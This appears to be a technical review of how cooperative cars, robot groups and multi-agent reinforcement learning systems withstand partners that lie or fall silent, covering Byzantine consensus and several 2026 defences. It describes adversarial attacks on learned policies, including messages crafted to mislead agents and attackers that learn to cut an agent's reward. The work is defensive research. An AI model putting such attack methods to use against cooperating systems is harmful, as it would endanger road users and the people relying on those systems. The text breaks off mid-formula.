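The team first added the attack to existing recordings, 102 scenarios from the simulated dataset OPV2V and 45 from V2X-Real, which other researchers recorded with real vehicles. They counted a case as dangerous if the vehicle's predicted path came within 3 metres of the victim. This happened in 19–50% of the simulated cases, depending on the perception network and how much the attacker knew, but in only 7–11% of the real ones. The summary includes only the "up to 50%" figure. The vehicles were further apart in the real recordings, which probably explains some of the difference.

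A car in a recording can't react, so the team also ran the attack in CARLA, a driving simulator in which the victim steers and brakes by itself. In 12 runs, the attack made a vehicle seem to move into the victim's lane, and the victim braked unnecessarily in nine. On average, it lost 11.7 km/h, about half its speed, within a second. In another 10 runs, the attack made a stopped vehicle seem to be out of the lane, and the victim braked late in four. Some runs ended in collisions at 12–14 km/h.

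These runs show that small false shifts can change how a car drives, but they are poor evidence of how often this would happen in traffic. With 12 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 91%, even on roads like those tested. The victim was driving at only about 22 km/h, and the lying car was its only partner, so no honest car could contradict the false position. Some attacks failed because the tracker smoothed the shift away or the victim was already keeping enough distance.

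The existing defences did badly on the recorded scenarios. The team set every threshold to flag 5% of honest cases, so random guessing would also catch 5% of attacks.

| Defence | Caught in simulated recordings | Caught in recordings from real vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| CAD | 5–13% | 6–7% |
| LUCIA | 5–9% | 4% |
| MADE | 7–8% | 6% |
| PoseGuard, the team's own | 58–84% | 49–53% |

PoseGuard does better because it checks only objects that matter to the car's route. It first picks out objects whose predicted paths come close to the car's. For each one, it compares the position given by the car's own sensors with the position given by the combined data. If the two positions differ, it compares the partners' features in the small area around that object, so the rest of the grid can't dilute the difference.

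The result is a clear improvement, but there are two reasons for caution. One is that flagging 5% of honest frames for a single object would mean about 30 false alarms a minute at ten frames a second. The first two steps should reduce this, but the team measured the 5% on the last step alone.

PoseGuard also catches strong attacks much better than weak ones. In single-frame tests with shifts of 0.5 to 2 metres, it caught 96–99% of the full attacks on simulated data. It caught only 9–15% of a weaker version, which still moved the object close to the intended place in 42–68% of cases. An attacker who knew about PoseGuard might choose the weaker version despite its lower success rate. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and say that PoseGuard doesn't guarantee protection.

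### Other defences from 2026

Liu and colleagues' defence, SABER, addresses the liar who is honest about nearly everything. An earlier Bayesian method, MATE, gives each partner a trust score based on all its reports. Suppose a partner reports 20 objects in each of 10 frames, and one of them is a ghost. That makes 190 correct reports and 10 false ones. If trust starts with one imaginary report of each kind, it becomes

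$$\frac{190 + 1}{200 + 2} \approx 95\%$$

SABER keeps a separate score for each suspicious pair of partner and object. For the ghost, the same calculation gives $1/12$, or about 8%. This is the partner's lowest score, so it limits the partner's overall trust. SABER checks each report against those from the other cars, excluding the partner it is assessing, so a car that sends a false report can't corroborate it.

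When cars shared boxes, SABER caught every car that invented one object and 90% of those that hid one, while flagging 3–6% of honest partners. MATE caught 97% of the cars that hid an object but only 11% of those that invented one, and it flagged 10–15% of honest partners. Each attack in this test lasted ten frames, and Liu and colleagues warn that a lie lasting one or two frames may end before SABER responds. A lying car that keeps switching objects also leaves less evidence about each one. If only one honest car can see the disputed place, SABER may be unable to tell whether that car or the attacker is lying.

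He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GLST*, focus more on several liars at once, whose features may agree with each other and make the honest cars look like outliers. Their defence combines three measures of trust: similarity across the whole grid, similarity in small areas, and agreement with the layout of objects in the receiving car's own view. They tested it against up to four liars acting independently. Liars who coordinate their false reports should be harder to detect. How many of them a group can withstand is a more general problem.

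| Defence | Attacks in the tests | What it has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, March | Altered features that cause large errors | The first frame |
| PoseGuard, May | Small shifts of one real object | The car's own sensors and some honest features |
| He and colleagues, July | Altered features, including a version made to look honest, from up to four liars | The car's own view |
| SABER, October | Hiding or inventing one to three objects | Other cars that can see the same place |

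The high scores therefore apply to different kinds of lie. Only PoseGuard's tests concentrated on small shifts. SABER would probably miss many of these, because it treats two boxes as the same object if their overlap is at least 30% of the area they cover together. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a 4-metre car shifted by a metre still overlaps its true position by about 45%. A car could run SABER and PoseGuard together to cover more kinds of lie, but it would get false alarms from both.

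### Partners that send nothing

When every partner is silent, the car has only its own sensors. In Li and colleagues' simulation, this lowered precision from 81.3% to 63.5%. Losing only some partners lowered it much less, to 78.0% with three honest partners left. But average precision is a poor guide to whether the car will detect the pedestrian behind the van if the only car with a clear view stops sending.

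Rejecting an honest partner has the same effect as receiving nothing from it. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the defences MATE and LUCIA flagged between 22% and 28% of partners before any attack had begun. A defence with that many false alarms can lose much of the benefit of sharing even if no car lies.

None of these methods reliably detects a partner that deliberately withholds what it sees. SABER doesn't count a missing message against the sender, which is reasonable because radio messages often get lost. It counts an unreported object against the sender only if the sender claims a clear view of where the object is. A liar can therefore claim that the van blocks its view too. Liu and colleagues explicitly leave this case out.

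The car can protect itself by treating a place as unknown if nobody has confirmed that it is clear, and driving accordingly. In the earlier example, a car that slows from 50 to 40 km/h can stop within 15 metres, so it doesn't need the partner's report. The car loses some time on every street with parked vans, but slowing down works equally well whether the partner is silent or hides the pedestrian.

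### Little evidence from real roads

In *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Fang and colleagues (2026) reviewed about 400 publications and found that researchers still mostly test cooperative driving in simulators, on curated datasets and offline. The research on lying partners follows this pattern. Li and colleagues, He and colleagues and the SABER team all used simulated data. Zhang and colleagues used recordings from real vehicles but added the false data afterwards, so it never affected how a real car drove.

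The research also focuses on sharing features, while existing standards cover sharing lists of objects. Results for one don't necessarily apply to the other, especially since a liar can edit a list more easily than it can alter features.

In Zhang and colleagues' comparisons of simulated and real recordings, the defences usually did worse on the real ones. CAD caught 47–73% of the larger single-frame shifts in simulation but 22% in the real recordings, because maps made from real sensor data often disagreed even when no car sent false data.

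## How many lying members can a group tolerate?

A connected car can expose a lying partner only if enough honest partners can see the same place. Computer scientists and control engineers study a more general version of this problem, in which the members of a group exchange values and try to agree even though some lie. If a liar can tell different members different things and messages are unsigned, agreement requires more than twice as many honest members as liars. Robots that only need their estimates to converge can use a simpler rule, but they may need more links to each other. Both approaches guarantee only agreement, so a group that follows the rules can still settle on a wrong answer.

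### One robot that never updates

Suppose five robots are estimating the depth of a channel. Four of them measure 10, 11, 12 and 13 metres, and the fifth always reports 100. In each round, every honest robot replaces its estimate with the average of all five values. After one round, the honest robots all estimate 29.2 metres. Each further round closes a fifth of the remaining gap to 100, so after 20 rounds their estimate is about 99 metres.

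*A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (Pirani, Mitra and Sundaram, 2022) describes a lie that is harder to counter. The fifth robot could report 100 once, as its starting value, and then average like the others. The group would settle on 29.2 metres, and nobody could detect the lie from the messages, because only that robot knows what it measured. Algorithms can therefore limit the error a lying member causes, but none can guarantee the correct average when a member may lie.

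### Why three members can't expose one liar

A group with up to $f$ Byzantine agents, which can send different lies to different members, can reach exact agreement if and only if it has at least $3f + 1$ members and a connectivity of at least $2f + 1$, meaning that at least that many separate paths join any two members. Yuan and Ishii (2022) give this classical result in *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication*.

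A group needs at least four members to tolerate one liar. To see why three aren't enough, suppose A has to tell B and C whether to turn left or right. B hears "left" from A, but C says A told it "right". Either A told them different things or C is lying about what A said, and B receives the same messages in both cases. If B ever sides with C, a lying C can turn B against an honest A. So B must always follow A, and by the same reasoning so must C. But then a lying A can send B left and C right. If A had to sign its messages, C couldn't invent one, and B could tell which of them had lied.

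A fourth member, D, solves the problem. B, C and D tell each other what they heard from A, so each has three versions and follows the majority. If D lies, B and C still each have two correct versions. If A lies, the other three are honest and end up with the same three versions, so they make the same choice.

The connectivity condition matters when members have to relay messages. With $2f + 1$ separate paths, $f$ liars can corrupt at most $f$ of them, so most copies arrive unaltered. Pirani and colleagues give an example with six agents, one of which corrupts its updates. An honest agent with either a direct link or three separate paths to every other agent recovers all six starting values exactly. Another honest agent has only two separate paths to one member, so it can't tell which of two agents is the liar. Recovering the values this way doesn't require a majority vote, but every agent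 needs to know the whole network and do a lot of computation.

Control engineers call an agent "malicious" if it can lie but sends everyone the same lie, and "Byzantine" if it can tell different members different lies. A radio broadcast such as AIS is closer to the malicious case, because every receiver in range gets the same message. An agent with a separate link to each member can send different lies.

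### Dropping the extremes

Robots often don't need exact agreement, as long as their estimates converge. They can then use a rule called W-MSR (Weighted Mean-Subsequence-Reduced), which requires no knowledge of the wider network. In each round, a robot:

1. collects its neighbours' values and compares them with its own;
2. drops the $F$ highest of the values above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than $F$;
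3. does the same with the lowest of the values below its own;
4. averages its own value with those that remain.

$F$ is the number of liars the robot is designed to tolerate. In the channel example, the robot that measured 11 metres has neighbours reporting 10, 12, 13 and 100. With $F = 1$ it drops 10 and 100, which leaves 11, 12 and 13, so its new estimate is 12. A plain average would have given 29.2.

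If all four honest robots do this, they converge on 12 metres. The average of their own measurements was 11.5, so the liar still had some influence. If it had reported −100 instead, the result would have been 11. A constant report of 13, which looks plausible, would have moved the result to about 12.08, slightly further than the report of 100 did. The rule does keep the result within the range of the honest measurements.

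This protection depends on choosing $F$ correctly. If the robot's neighbours report 10, 12, 99 and 100, and the last two are lying, a robot using $F = 1$ drops only 10 and 100, and its estimate jumps to 40.7. A larger $F$ would guard against this, but the robot would also discard more honest values. Yuan and Ishii suggest basing $F$ on past experience, perhaps with a safety margin, but this isn't much help against a new attacker. Cars that sample groups of partners also have to estimate how many are lying, and learned policies that vote on teammates' messages have a similar problem.

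### How many links are enough?

Ordinary connectivity doesn't guarantee agreement under W-MSR. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) gives an example with no liars. There are two groups of ten robots, and each robot has links to everyone in its own group and to one robot in the other. The first group starts with the value 0 and the second with 1. With $F = 1$, each robot drops the one value that differs from its own, which is the only new information it receives, so the groups never agree. Similarly, a cautious car might reject the one partner that can see a hidden pedestrian.

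A property called $r$-robustness prevents this. A network is $r$-robust if, for any two separate groups of its members, at least one group contains a member with at least $r$ neighbours outside that group. That member can drop at most $2F$ values, so if $r = 2F + 1$, it always keeps at least one value from outside its group.

Five fully connected robots meet this condition for $F = 1$, which requires 3-robustness. In any two separate groups of the five, the smaller has at most two members, and each of those has at least three neighbours outside it. Four robots don't meet it, because splitting them into two pairs leaves each robot with only two neighbours outside its pair. More generally, according to *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (Lee and Panagou, 2025), a fully connected network of $n$ agents is $\lceil n/2 \rceil$-robust, and no network of that size is more robust.

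A related condition, $(r, s)$-robustness, also depends on how many members have enough neighbours outside their group. For any two groups that share no members, either every member of one group must have at least $r$ neighbours outside it, or at least $s$ members of the two groups combined must have at least $r$ neighbours outside their own group.

| What the liars can do | Goal | Condition | Smallest fully connected group that meets it for one liar |
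|---|---|---|---|
| Send different lies; up to $f$ in the whole group | Exact agreement without signatures | At least $3f + 1$ members and connectivity of at least $2f + 1$; necessary and sufficient | 4 |
| Send different lies; up to $F$ among any honest agent's neighbours | Convergence with W-MSR | $(2F + 1)$-robust; sufficient | 5 |
| Send everyone the same lie; up to $F$ in the whole group | Convergence with W-MSR | $(F + 1, F + 1)$-robust; necessary and sufficient | 3 |

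*Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks* (2022) proves that the last condition is necessary, noting that the original paper didn't give a clean proof. A network that fails the $(2F + 1)$ condition may still converge, but Pirani and colleagues report that for any $F$ above zero, some $2F$-robust network fails to reach agreement.

A liar can do more harm by telling different robots different values. Suppose two honest robots start at 10 and 12, and a third robot lies. If the liar tells both of them 100, the robot at 10 discards the 100 and moves towards 12, while the other stays at 12, so they converge. If the liar tells the lower robot 0 and the higher one 100, each honest robot discards both of its neighbours' values, so neither ever moves.

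Checking how robust a large network is takes an impractical amount of computation, and the links between moving robots keep changing. In *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* (2025), Lee and Panagou offer a simpler test of whether a group of $n$ robots can tolerate up to $F$ liars that tell everyone the same thing. It is enough for each honest robot to keep at least $F + \lfloor n/2 \rfloor$ neighbours. In a group of 20 with two possible liars, that means 12 neighbours each. The robots therefore have to stay fairly close together, which is a drawback when they have to search a large area. The test also assumes that the liars move normally and lie only in their messages.

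If agents relay values over several links, a sparser network can be sufficient. However, a liar can then alter the values it relays as well as its own. Yuan and Ishii's version of W-MSR therefore drops extreme values according to how many agents could have corrupted them, rather than dropping a fixed number.

### Agreement on a false value

W-MSR can spread an error even when every member is honest. Suppose five boats each estimate a buoy's position by adding a radar measurement to their own GNSS fix. A spoofer shifts four of the fixes 500 metres east, but the fifth boat's receiver resists the counterfeit signal. With $F = 1$, the four deceived boats drop the fifth boat's correct value as an outlier. The fifth boat can drop only one of the four false values, so its estimate moves 375 metres east in the first round and eventually reaches the same 500-metre error as the others.

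This is consistent with the theorem, because no boat lied and the result is within the range of the boats' starting estimates. But the theorem covers only a limited number of bad values, and one spoofer can create any number of them.

The rule also requires several agents to have values for the same thing. In *Probabilistically Resilient Multi-Robot Informative Path Planning* (Wehbe and Williams, 2022), each robot explores a different area. If only one robot has measured a place, the others have nothing to compare its report with. The robots instead agree on two general parameters of their map, which describe how much the measured quantity varies and over what distance. This limits how far a liar can distort those parameters, but it doesn't show which individual measurements are false.

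Ships' position reports have the same weakness. Each ship reports its own position, so a vote is possible only if other ships have measured that position by radar. Even then, someone using one transmitter to pose as many ships could outvote the honest ones.

Positions add a complication because they have two coordinates. Applying W-MSR to latitude and longitude separately can combine one boat's latitude with another's longitude, and the result may lie outside the area between the honest positions, which in a river bend could mean on land. According to Pirani and colleagues, finding a point that is certain to lie between the honest positions requires $(F + 1)(d + 1)$ agents, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. For one liar ($F = 1$) on a flat map ($d = 2$), that is six agents.

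### Trust from physical evidence

Counting votes fails when most of the voters are lying. Robots can tolerate a lying majority if they have evidence about each sender that is independent of its reports. Yemini, Nedić and colleagues (2021) give the example of a radio signal's direction in *Characterizing Trust and Resilience in Distributed Consensus for Cyberphysical Systems*. The receiving robot can measure this direction from the signal itself. If ten supposed robots all transmit from the same direction, they may well be one robot. A camera image showing nothing at a robot's reported position would provide similar evidence.

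A single check may be wrong, since radio signals reflect off walls and cameras miss things, but many checks together can be very reliable. Suppose honest senders pass a check 60% of the time and liars pass 40% of the time. A robot that trusts senders who pass more than half of their checks would misjudge about 2% of them after 100 independent checks, and fewer than one in 10,000 after 400.

*How Physicality Enables Trust* (Gil, Yemini and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which each robot keeps a history of such scores. It averages the values from neighbours it currently trusts, giving them equal weight, and ignores the rest. The honest robots can then converge however many liars there are, which is a much stronger result than any voting rule can offer. But the method requires the average scores of honest robots and liars to differ in a known way, and an attacker who can imitate the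 physical evidence removes that difference.

Early mistakes also matter because a liar can influence the honest robots' estimates before they learn to ignore it, so earlier methods collected scores for a while before averaging anything. In *The Role of Confidence for Trust-based Resilient Consensus (Extended Version)* (Ballotta and Yemini, 2024), robots start immediately but give their neighbours less weight until they are more confident about whom to trust. Some error remains, and the best setting depends on how reliable the scores are.

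The evidence must also be relevant to the claim being checked. The direction of a signal can help expose a robot that lies about its position or identity, but a robot that reports its position truthfully can still lie about the depth of the channel.

### One liar in a taxi fleet

In *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems*, Francos, Garces and colleagues (2026) tested a combination of physical evidence and past behaviour on a simulated fleet of autonomous taxis. The simulation used a road map of central San Francisco and real taxi demand records. A central server assigned passengers to vehicles based on the locations the vehicles reported, and revised the assignments as conditions changed. The fleet had 35 honest vehicles, roughly the minimum needed to keep up with demand.

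The researchers then added vehicles that falsified their locations to attract passengers and never picked them up. One was enough to destabilise the fleet, although it made up less than 3% of the vehicles. It could still do this when the researchers limited how far it could falsify its location, as long as the limit was loose enough. The thresholds for voting don't apply here, because the server used each vehicle's reported location without checking it.

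In this study, a lying member "destabilises" a fleet if the number of waiting passengers plus all cancellations so far grows, on average, without limit. The cancellation total can never fall, so even a low but steady rate of cancellations counts as instability. The result shows that one liar can cause lasting harm to a fleet with no spare capacity, but not that the service collapses.

The defence gives each vehicle two trust scores. The location score compares the vehicle's reported location with an independent reference and averages the results over 67 minutes. The behaviour score rises when the vehicle picks up a passenger and falls when it fails to. The server permanently removes a vehicle if either score is bad enough. The location score detected large lies sooner, while the behaviour score eventually detected vehicles whose false locations were close to their true ones. Using both left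 the fewest liars in the fleet and wrongly removed few honest vehicles.

The behaviour score is slow to exclude liars, however. With the published settings, a vehicle that never picks anyone up must collect 32 penalties before the server removes it on this score alone. One failed request can bring two penalties, so removal takes at least 16 requests. Each successful pickup allows nine more penalties, so the server would never remove a liar on this score if it picked up one passenger for every nine penalties. Francos and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test liars who sometimes do their job.

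Cancellations could keep rising even after the server had removed the liars. This happened in tests of a planner that simulated only ten minutes ahead before choosing assignments. Simulating further ahead helped, and so did a larger fleet of 49 honest vehicles.

The team used real GPS spoofing data to set how location scores should vary, but the simulation compared each reported location with the vehicle's true one, which might not be available to a real operator. The operator would then need another source, such as roadside cameras, and the score would be only as accurate as that source.

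### When a member says nothing

If the lying taxi had sent no reports, the server would have left it out and the 35 honest vehicles could have met the demand. Silence is usually less harmful than lying in models of agreement too, because a silent member adds no false value. If up to $f$ members can fail, but only by falling silent, $f + 1$ separate paths are enough to get a message through, because at least one path will work and any message that arrives is true. When members can lie, the number rises to $2f + 1$.

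Yuan and Ishii assume that a malicious agent may stay silent. In their basic model, agents exchange messages in fixed rounds and know which messages to expect. A missing message therefore shows that some agent is faulty, though it may be an agent that should have relayed the message rather than the original sender.

Silence still reduces the group's safety margin. If the fifth robot in the channel example sends nothing, the robot at 11 metres has neighbours at 10, 12 and 13. It drops 10 and 13 as a precaution, even though both are honest, and gets 11.5. The group has also lost a member that could have helped outvote a liar.

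Without fixed rounds, an agent can't tell whether a message is late or will never come. Yuan and Ishii cite a classical result that, in this setting, a single misbehaving agent can make exact agreement impossible for any deterministic method. Their method sets a maximum delay and aims for convergence rather than exact agreement.

A ship's crew has no complete list of which vessels should be reporting, so it can use a time limit only to detect when a ship it was already following has gone silent.

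## Can learned policies withstand silent or lying teammates?

An engineer who programs a robot to ignore the most extreme values its neighbours report decides in advance how much the robot trusts them. In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), agents instead learn by trial and error how much weight to give each other's messages. If every message in training arrives and is true, the agents learn to rely on all of them.

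Training agents with missing or false messages makes them depend less on what their teammates report. One method guarantees that a few lying teammates can't push an agent outside the range of actions that honest messages support, if honest teammates are a large enough majority. The test results below all come from simulation, and they cover brief or random errors much better than lies that continue for minutes.

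### How agents learn what to send

The simplest way for agents to communicate is to share everything they observe, but this can take more bandwidth than a radio link has. *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) describes two alternatives. In RIAL, an agent picks one message from a fixed set at each step and learns from its rewards which to send, just as it learns which action to take. In CommNet, agents exchange lists of numbers over several rounds before they act.

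In *Learning to Communicate Locally for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, Vyaltsev, Sagirova and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots to cross a grid without colliding. Each robot sees an 11-by-11 area and exchanges lists of numbers with up to 12 neighbours for four rounds before it moves. The robots learn by imitating a central planner, but they aren't told what to put in their messages. When a robot chooses a wrong move, the training software traces the error back through the messages the robot received and adjusts the network that produced them, so the messages come to contain whatever helps the receiver choose the planner's move.

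This process doesn't teach a robot to doubt messages. Checking them doesn't help if they are always true, and the robot never practices acting without them. The resulting policy is like the ship tracker that gives AIS 96% of the weight, except that an engineer can't find a corresponding weight in the network and lower it.

Vyaltsev and colleagues also tested what happened when each robot received only its own message but could still see its neighbours. In mazes, the share of runs in which every robot reached its goal fell from 100% to 28% with 32 robots and from 87% to 6% with 64.

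### Training for silence

One remedy is to delete messages at random during training. An agent that relies on a single teammate loses reward whenever that teammate's message is missing, so it learns to use other sources and to act sensibly when no messages arrive.

The message deletions used in training have to resemble the silence that the agents will meet later. Suppose an agent has four teammates and the simulator deletes each message independently 20% of the time. All four messages are missing in only $0.2^4$, or 0.16%, of steps, so the agent hardly ever practises acting without messages, even though a jammer could block all four teammates for minutes.

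Random deletion also doesn't replace the missing information. *Value-Aware Prediction for Robust Multi-Agent Coordination Under Communication Loss* (Kafadar, Özaltun et al., 2026) improves on MARO, an earlier method that tries to predict this information. During training, when every message arrives, a network learns how all the agents' observations change from one step to the next. Each agent then gets a copy of this network. When a teammate's message is missing, the agent adds the predicted change to the previous observation and acts on the result as if the teammate had sent it.

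Their improvement concerns which training examples the predictor learns from. MARO gives every example equal weight, including random moves that the agents tried once and abandoned. The new version gives each example a weight proportional to

$$\max(0,\ 1 + \lambda A)$$

where $A$ is the advantage, a measure of how much better an action turned out than the agents' average expectation. With $\lambda = 1$, an example with an advantage of 1 counts twice as much as an average one, and an example with an advantage of −1 doesn't count at all. The predictor therefore concentrates on behaviour that the agents are likely to keep.

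The team tested both versions on five small tasks with two to four agents. Scores closer to zero are better:

| Task | All messages arrive | No messages, MARO | No messages, new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| HearSee | −24 | −103 | −38 |
| SimpleSpreadXY-2 | −154 | −214 | −189 |
| SimpleSpreadXY-4 | −834 | −1,264 | −1,134 |
| SpreadBlindfold | −423 | −422 | −425 |
| SpeakerListener | −27 | −27 | −27 |

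The new version recovered over 80% of the loss in HearSee, and about 40% and 30% in the two SimpleSpreadXY tasks. In the last two tasks, silence did not lower the score even with MARO, so there was no loss to recover. Kafadar and colleagues report an average gain of more than 20% in the tasks where MARO's performance dropped, but most of this comes from HearSee. With no messages, the score improved by 63% in HearSee and by only 10–12% in the two SimpleSpreadXY tasks.

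Silence did surprisingly little harm in SpeakerListener, where the moving agent can't see its goal and depends on a teammate to describe it. The predictor works forward from an earlier joint observation, so the agents may have had a complete observation at the start of each run. If so, these tests show how long old information stays useful, but not how an agent copes with a teammate it has never heard from.

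The policy's input also doesn't mark which observations are predicted and which are real. A Kalman filter's calculated error grows while a ship is silent, which could prompt a wider margin, but here the agent treats a prediction the same way after one missing message as after fifty. The simulator dropped messages at random, so the tests don't show how well the method handles a long outage that starts suddenly.

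### Noise in place of messages

Vyaltsev and colleagues also tested what they call message failure, but they replaced messages with random numbers instead of removing them. In these runs on random maps, success means that every robot reached its goal in time:

| Robots | No noise | 20% of messages replaced | 50% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 100% success, 18 collisions | 100%, 31 | 100%, 81 |
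| 48 | 100%, 72 | 98%, 138 | 94%, 301 |
| 64 | 98%, 219 | 93%, 431 | 77%, 821 |

For real robots, the collisions matter more than the success rates. With 32 robots and half the messages replaced, every run still succeeded, but collisions more than quadrupled. The simulator handles a collision by making the robots wait, so it only delays them.

This test provides little evidence about how robots handle silent teammates, because a robot can detect that a message is missing, whereas random numbers enter its network like any other message. It also provides little evidence about deliberate lies, because the noise is unrelated to the robots' situation.

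The team also ran the policy on three wheeled robots in a physical maze. A central system shared the robots' positions, and the team removed other robots from each robot's local obstacle map so that only the learned policy handled avoidance. With this setup, a robot would probably not stop for another robot even if its laser scanner detected it. The team tested message failure only in simulation.

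### Lies chosen to do damage

A deliberate attacker can do more harm than random noise. Standen and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the whole policy and alters some of the messages one agent receives. Such an attacker can work out which messages most influence the agent's decision, and when.

An attack that changes an agent's decision may do little harm, because the agent's second-best action may be nearly as good as its best. Standen and colleagues therefore also designed attacks that favour the actions the agent rates as worst. Their methods made attacks more effective in half of the 30 scenarios they tried. Random noise alone is thus a fairly easy test of a defence, though a well-informed attacker doesn't always do better.

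### Acting on pairs of messages

*Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) introduces the ablated message ensemble, a defence that works whatever the false messages contain. During training, the agent acts on a small random group of the messages it receives, such as two out of eight. After training, it works out its action for every possible group of that size, then takes the most common one, or the median if the action is a quantity such as speed.

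Eight messages form 28 pairs. If two messages are false, the six true ones form

$$\binom{6}{2} = 15$$

pairs with no false message in them. Even if the other 13 pairs all call for an extreme speed, the median stays within the range that the 15 clean pairs suggest. If three messages are false, only 10 pairs are clean and the liars can move the median as far as they like.

| Messages received | False | Group size | Clean groups | Are most groups clean? |
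|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 15 of 28 | Yes |
| 8 | 3 | 2 | 10 of 28 | No |
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 5 of 8 | Yes |
| 8 | 2 | 3 | 20 of 56 | No |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 10 of 21 | No |

Smaller groups tolerate more liars but give the agent less information for each decision. Silence also weakens the guarantee, as the last row shows. If one honest teammate stops sending, the guarantee no longer holds with two liars among the remaining seven, unless the agent switches to single messages.

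When an agent chooses between separate actions, such as left, right and stop, false messages can decide the vote even if most pairs are clean. Suppose 8 of the 15 clean pairs vote for left and 7 for right. The 13 pairs that contain a false message could all vote for stop and win. The guarantee therefore requires the winning action to get at least 14 of the 28 votes, so that at least one clean pair must have voted for it. The agent can check this at every step if it knows the maximum number of liars.

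This requirement is weaker than the $3f + 1$ members needed for exact agreement without signatures, because the agent only has to choose its own action. But like other voting rules, this one fails if one attacker can pose as many teammates.

The guarantee also allows some bad decisions. If half the clean pairs lead to swerving left around an obstacle and half lead to swerving right, the median action may be to drive straight into it. Sun and colleagues argue that actions within the range are often reasonably safe, especially when the clean pairs lead to similar actions.

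The method also assumes that honest messages overlap, which is a more serious problem. Each teammate's message appears in only 7 of the 28 pairs. If only one teammate has seen a pedestrian, the other 21 pairs can outvote its warning even when nobody is lying.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on nine agents searching for food and on ten distributors managing stock. Their strongest attacker learned by trial and error how to reduce one agent's reward, so it could adapt to the defence. With one or two false messages, the defended agent earned about as much as with none. With three, it still did better than undefended agents, although the guarantee for pairs no longer applied. Undefended agents sometimes did worse than agents that didn't communicate.

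The guarantee covers every lie within the limit, including the most damaging one, which a trained attacker may not find. This makes it the strongest of these results against an adaptive attacker.

### Judging each message separately

The ensemble treats all teammates alike, even if the agent has evidence against one of them. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*, give the example of a message that places a target at coordinates the receiving agent has already searched. That agent should be able to recognise the message as false.

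In one method, the agent first scores each possible action from its own observations and memory. Each message then raises or lowers these scores by an amount that is first multiplied by a reliability between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent's own scores are 2 for left and 1 for right, and a message would add 3 to right. At full reliability, right wins 4 to 2. At a reliability of 0.1, left wins 2 to 1.3.

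A second network learns to estimate how reliable each message is. The researchers replaced a third of the messages with random ones and another third with ones designed to mislead. They labelled a message reliable if it favoured the action the agent would have chosen without interference. A false message can therefore count as reliable if it happens to favour that action, and a true one can count as unreliable.

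Yu and colleagues report that the method did better than three alternatives, including the ablated message ensemble, on three simulated tasks. They tested it against four types of attack, some of which used the agents' own networks to find harmful messages. But the method has no guarantee like the ensemble's, and an agent, like a connected car, can't check a report about something it hasn't observed itself.

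### Finding the faulty agent

Another approach is to identify faulty agents from their behaviour over time. *BARD-MARL* (Murimi, 2026) tried this on simulated traffic lights, where a learned policy controls each junction and exchanges information with its neighbours. The detector uses how each light moves between traffic situations and signal phases, and how likely the communication network is to connect it to other lights. It then ranks the lights by how unusual they are.

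The table gives scores for the version that combines all this evidence and for a simple test for unusual observations. A score is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty light ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Each score is an average over tests with 10%, 20% and 30% of the lights faulty.

| Fault | 25 lights: combined | 25 lights: simple | 100 lights: combined | 100 lights: simple |
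|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queue information inverted | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Random sensor noise | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Light stuck on one phase | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Several lights forced to the same phase | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.89 | 0.71 |

The detector works well on a large grid when faulty lights behave strangely, but performs close to chance when only their sensor readings are noisy. Another version, which weights the two kinds of evidence equally, scored 0.75 for inverted queues on the small grid and 0.39 on the large one, where it rated honest lights as more suspicious than faulty ones.

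The best score was 0.98, on the large grid with 10% of the lights faulty. The detector flagged ten lights in those tests, and about eight were faulty. However, it flagged ten because Murimi gave it the true share of faulty lights, which an operator wouldn't know.

Cutting communication with the flagged lights wasn't a reliable remedy. It helped in some conditions but not others, and in one test with random noise it made matters significantly worse. The faults followed fixed scripts, so the results don't show whether an attacker could learn to behave normally enough to avoid being flagged.

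### Comparing copies during training

Agents may also exchange information while they learn, and an attacker who alters it can spoil the policy they learn. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026) protects this stage by having each agent pass on what its neighbours sent. The receiver accepts a value only if enough identical copies arrive by different routes, much as a group of four can tolerate one liar by comparing what each member heard.

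W-MSR can leave a small bias in the result. Lee and Panagou prove that agents using their method learn exactly what they would have learned without an attack. The proof holds for any attack within the limit, including an adaptive one, but covers only simple linear models of the rewards.

The method also assumes that every agent is honest and that the attacker can alter messages only in transit. If an agent sends a false value, either because it is lying or because its sensor is wrong, all the copies agree and the receiver accepts it.

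### Drones that all have false positions

In the methods so far, an agent has accurate observations of its own or at least some honest teammates. A small drone that relies on GPS may have neither, because interference can affect its own position readings and its neighbours' reports at the same time. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation*, Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026) trained drones for this situation. By contrast, the learned ship policy tested under GPS spoofing had to cope only with errors in the ship's own position readings.

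The simulated drones fly along two routes of about 10 kilometres that cross and later merge. They keep apart only by changing speed, once a second. Each drone acts on its own position, speed and heading and those of up to five neighbours. At each step, with probability $R$, an adversary replaces all of these values with false ones. It can shift each coordinate by up to 60 metres, each speed by 2 metres a second and each heading by 5 degrees. If it shifts the observed positions of two drones in opposite directions, the apparent distance between them can be wrong by up to 170 metres.

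Finding the worst false picture by trial and error would be slow, so the team uses a formula:

$$\tilde{S} = S - \kappa \odot \text{sign}(\nabla V(S))$$

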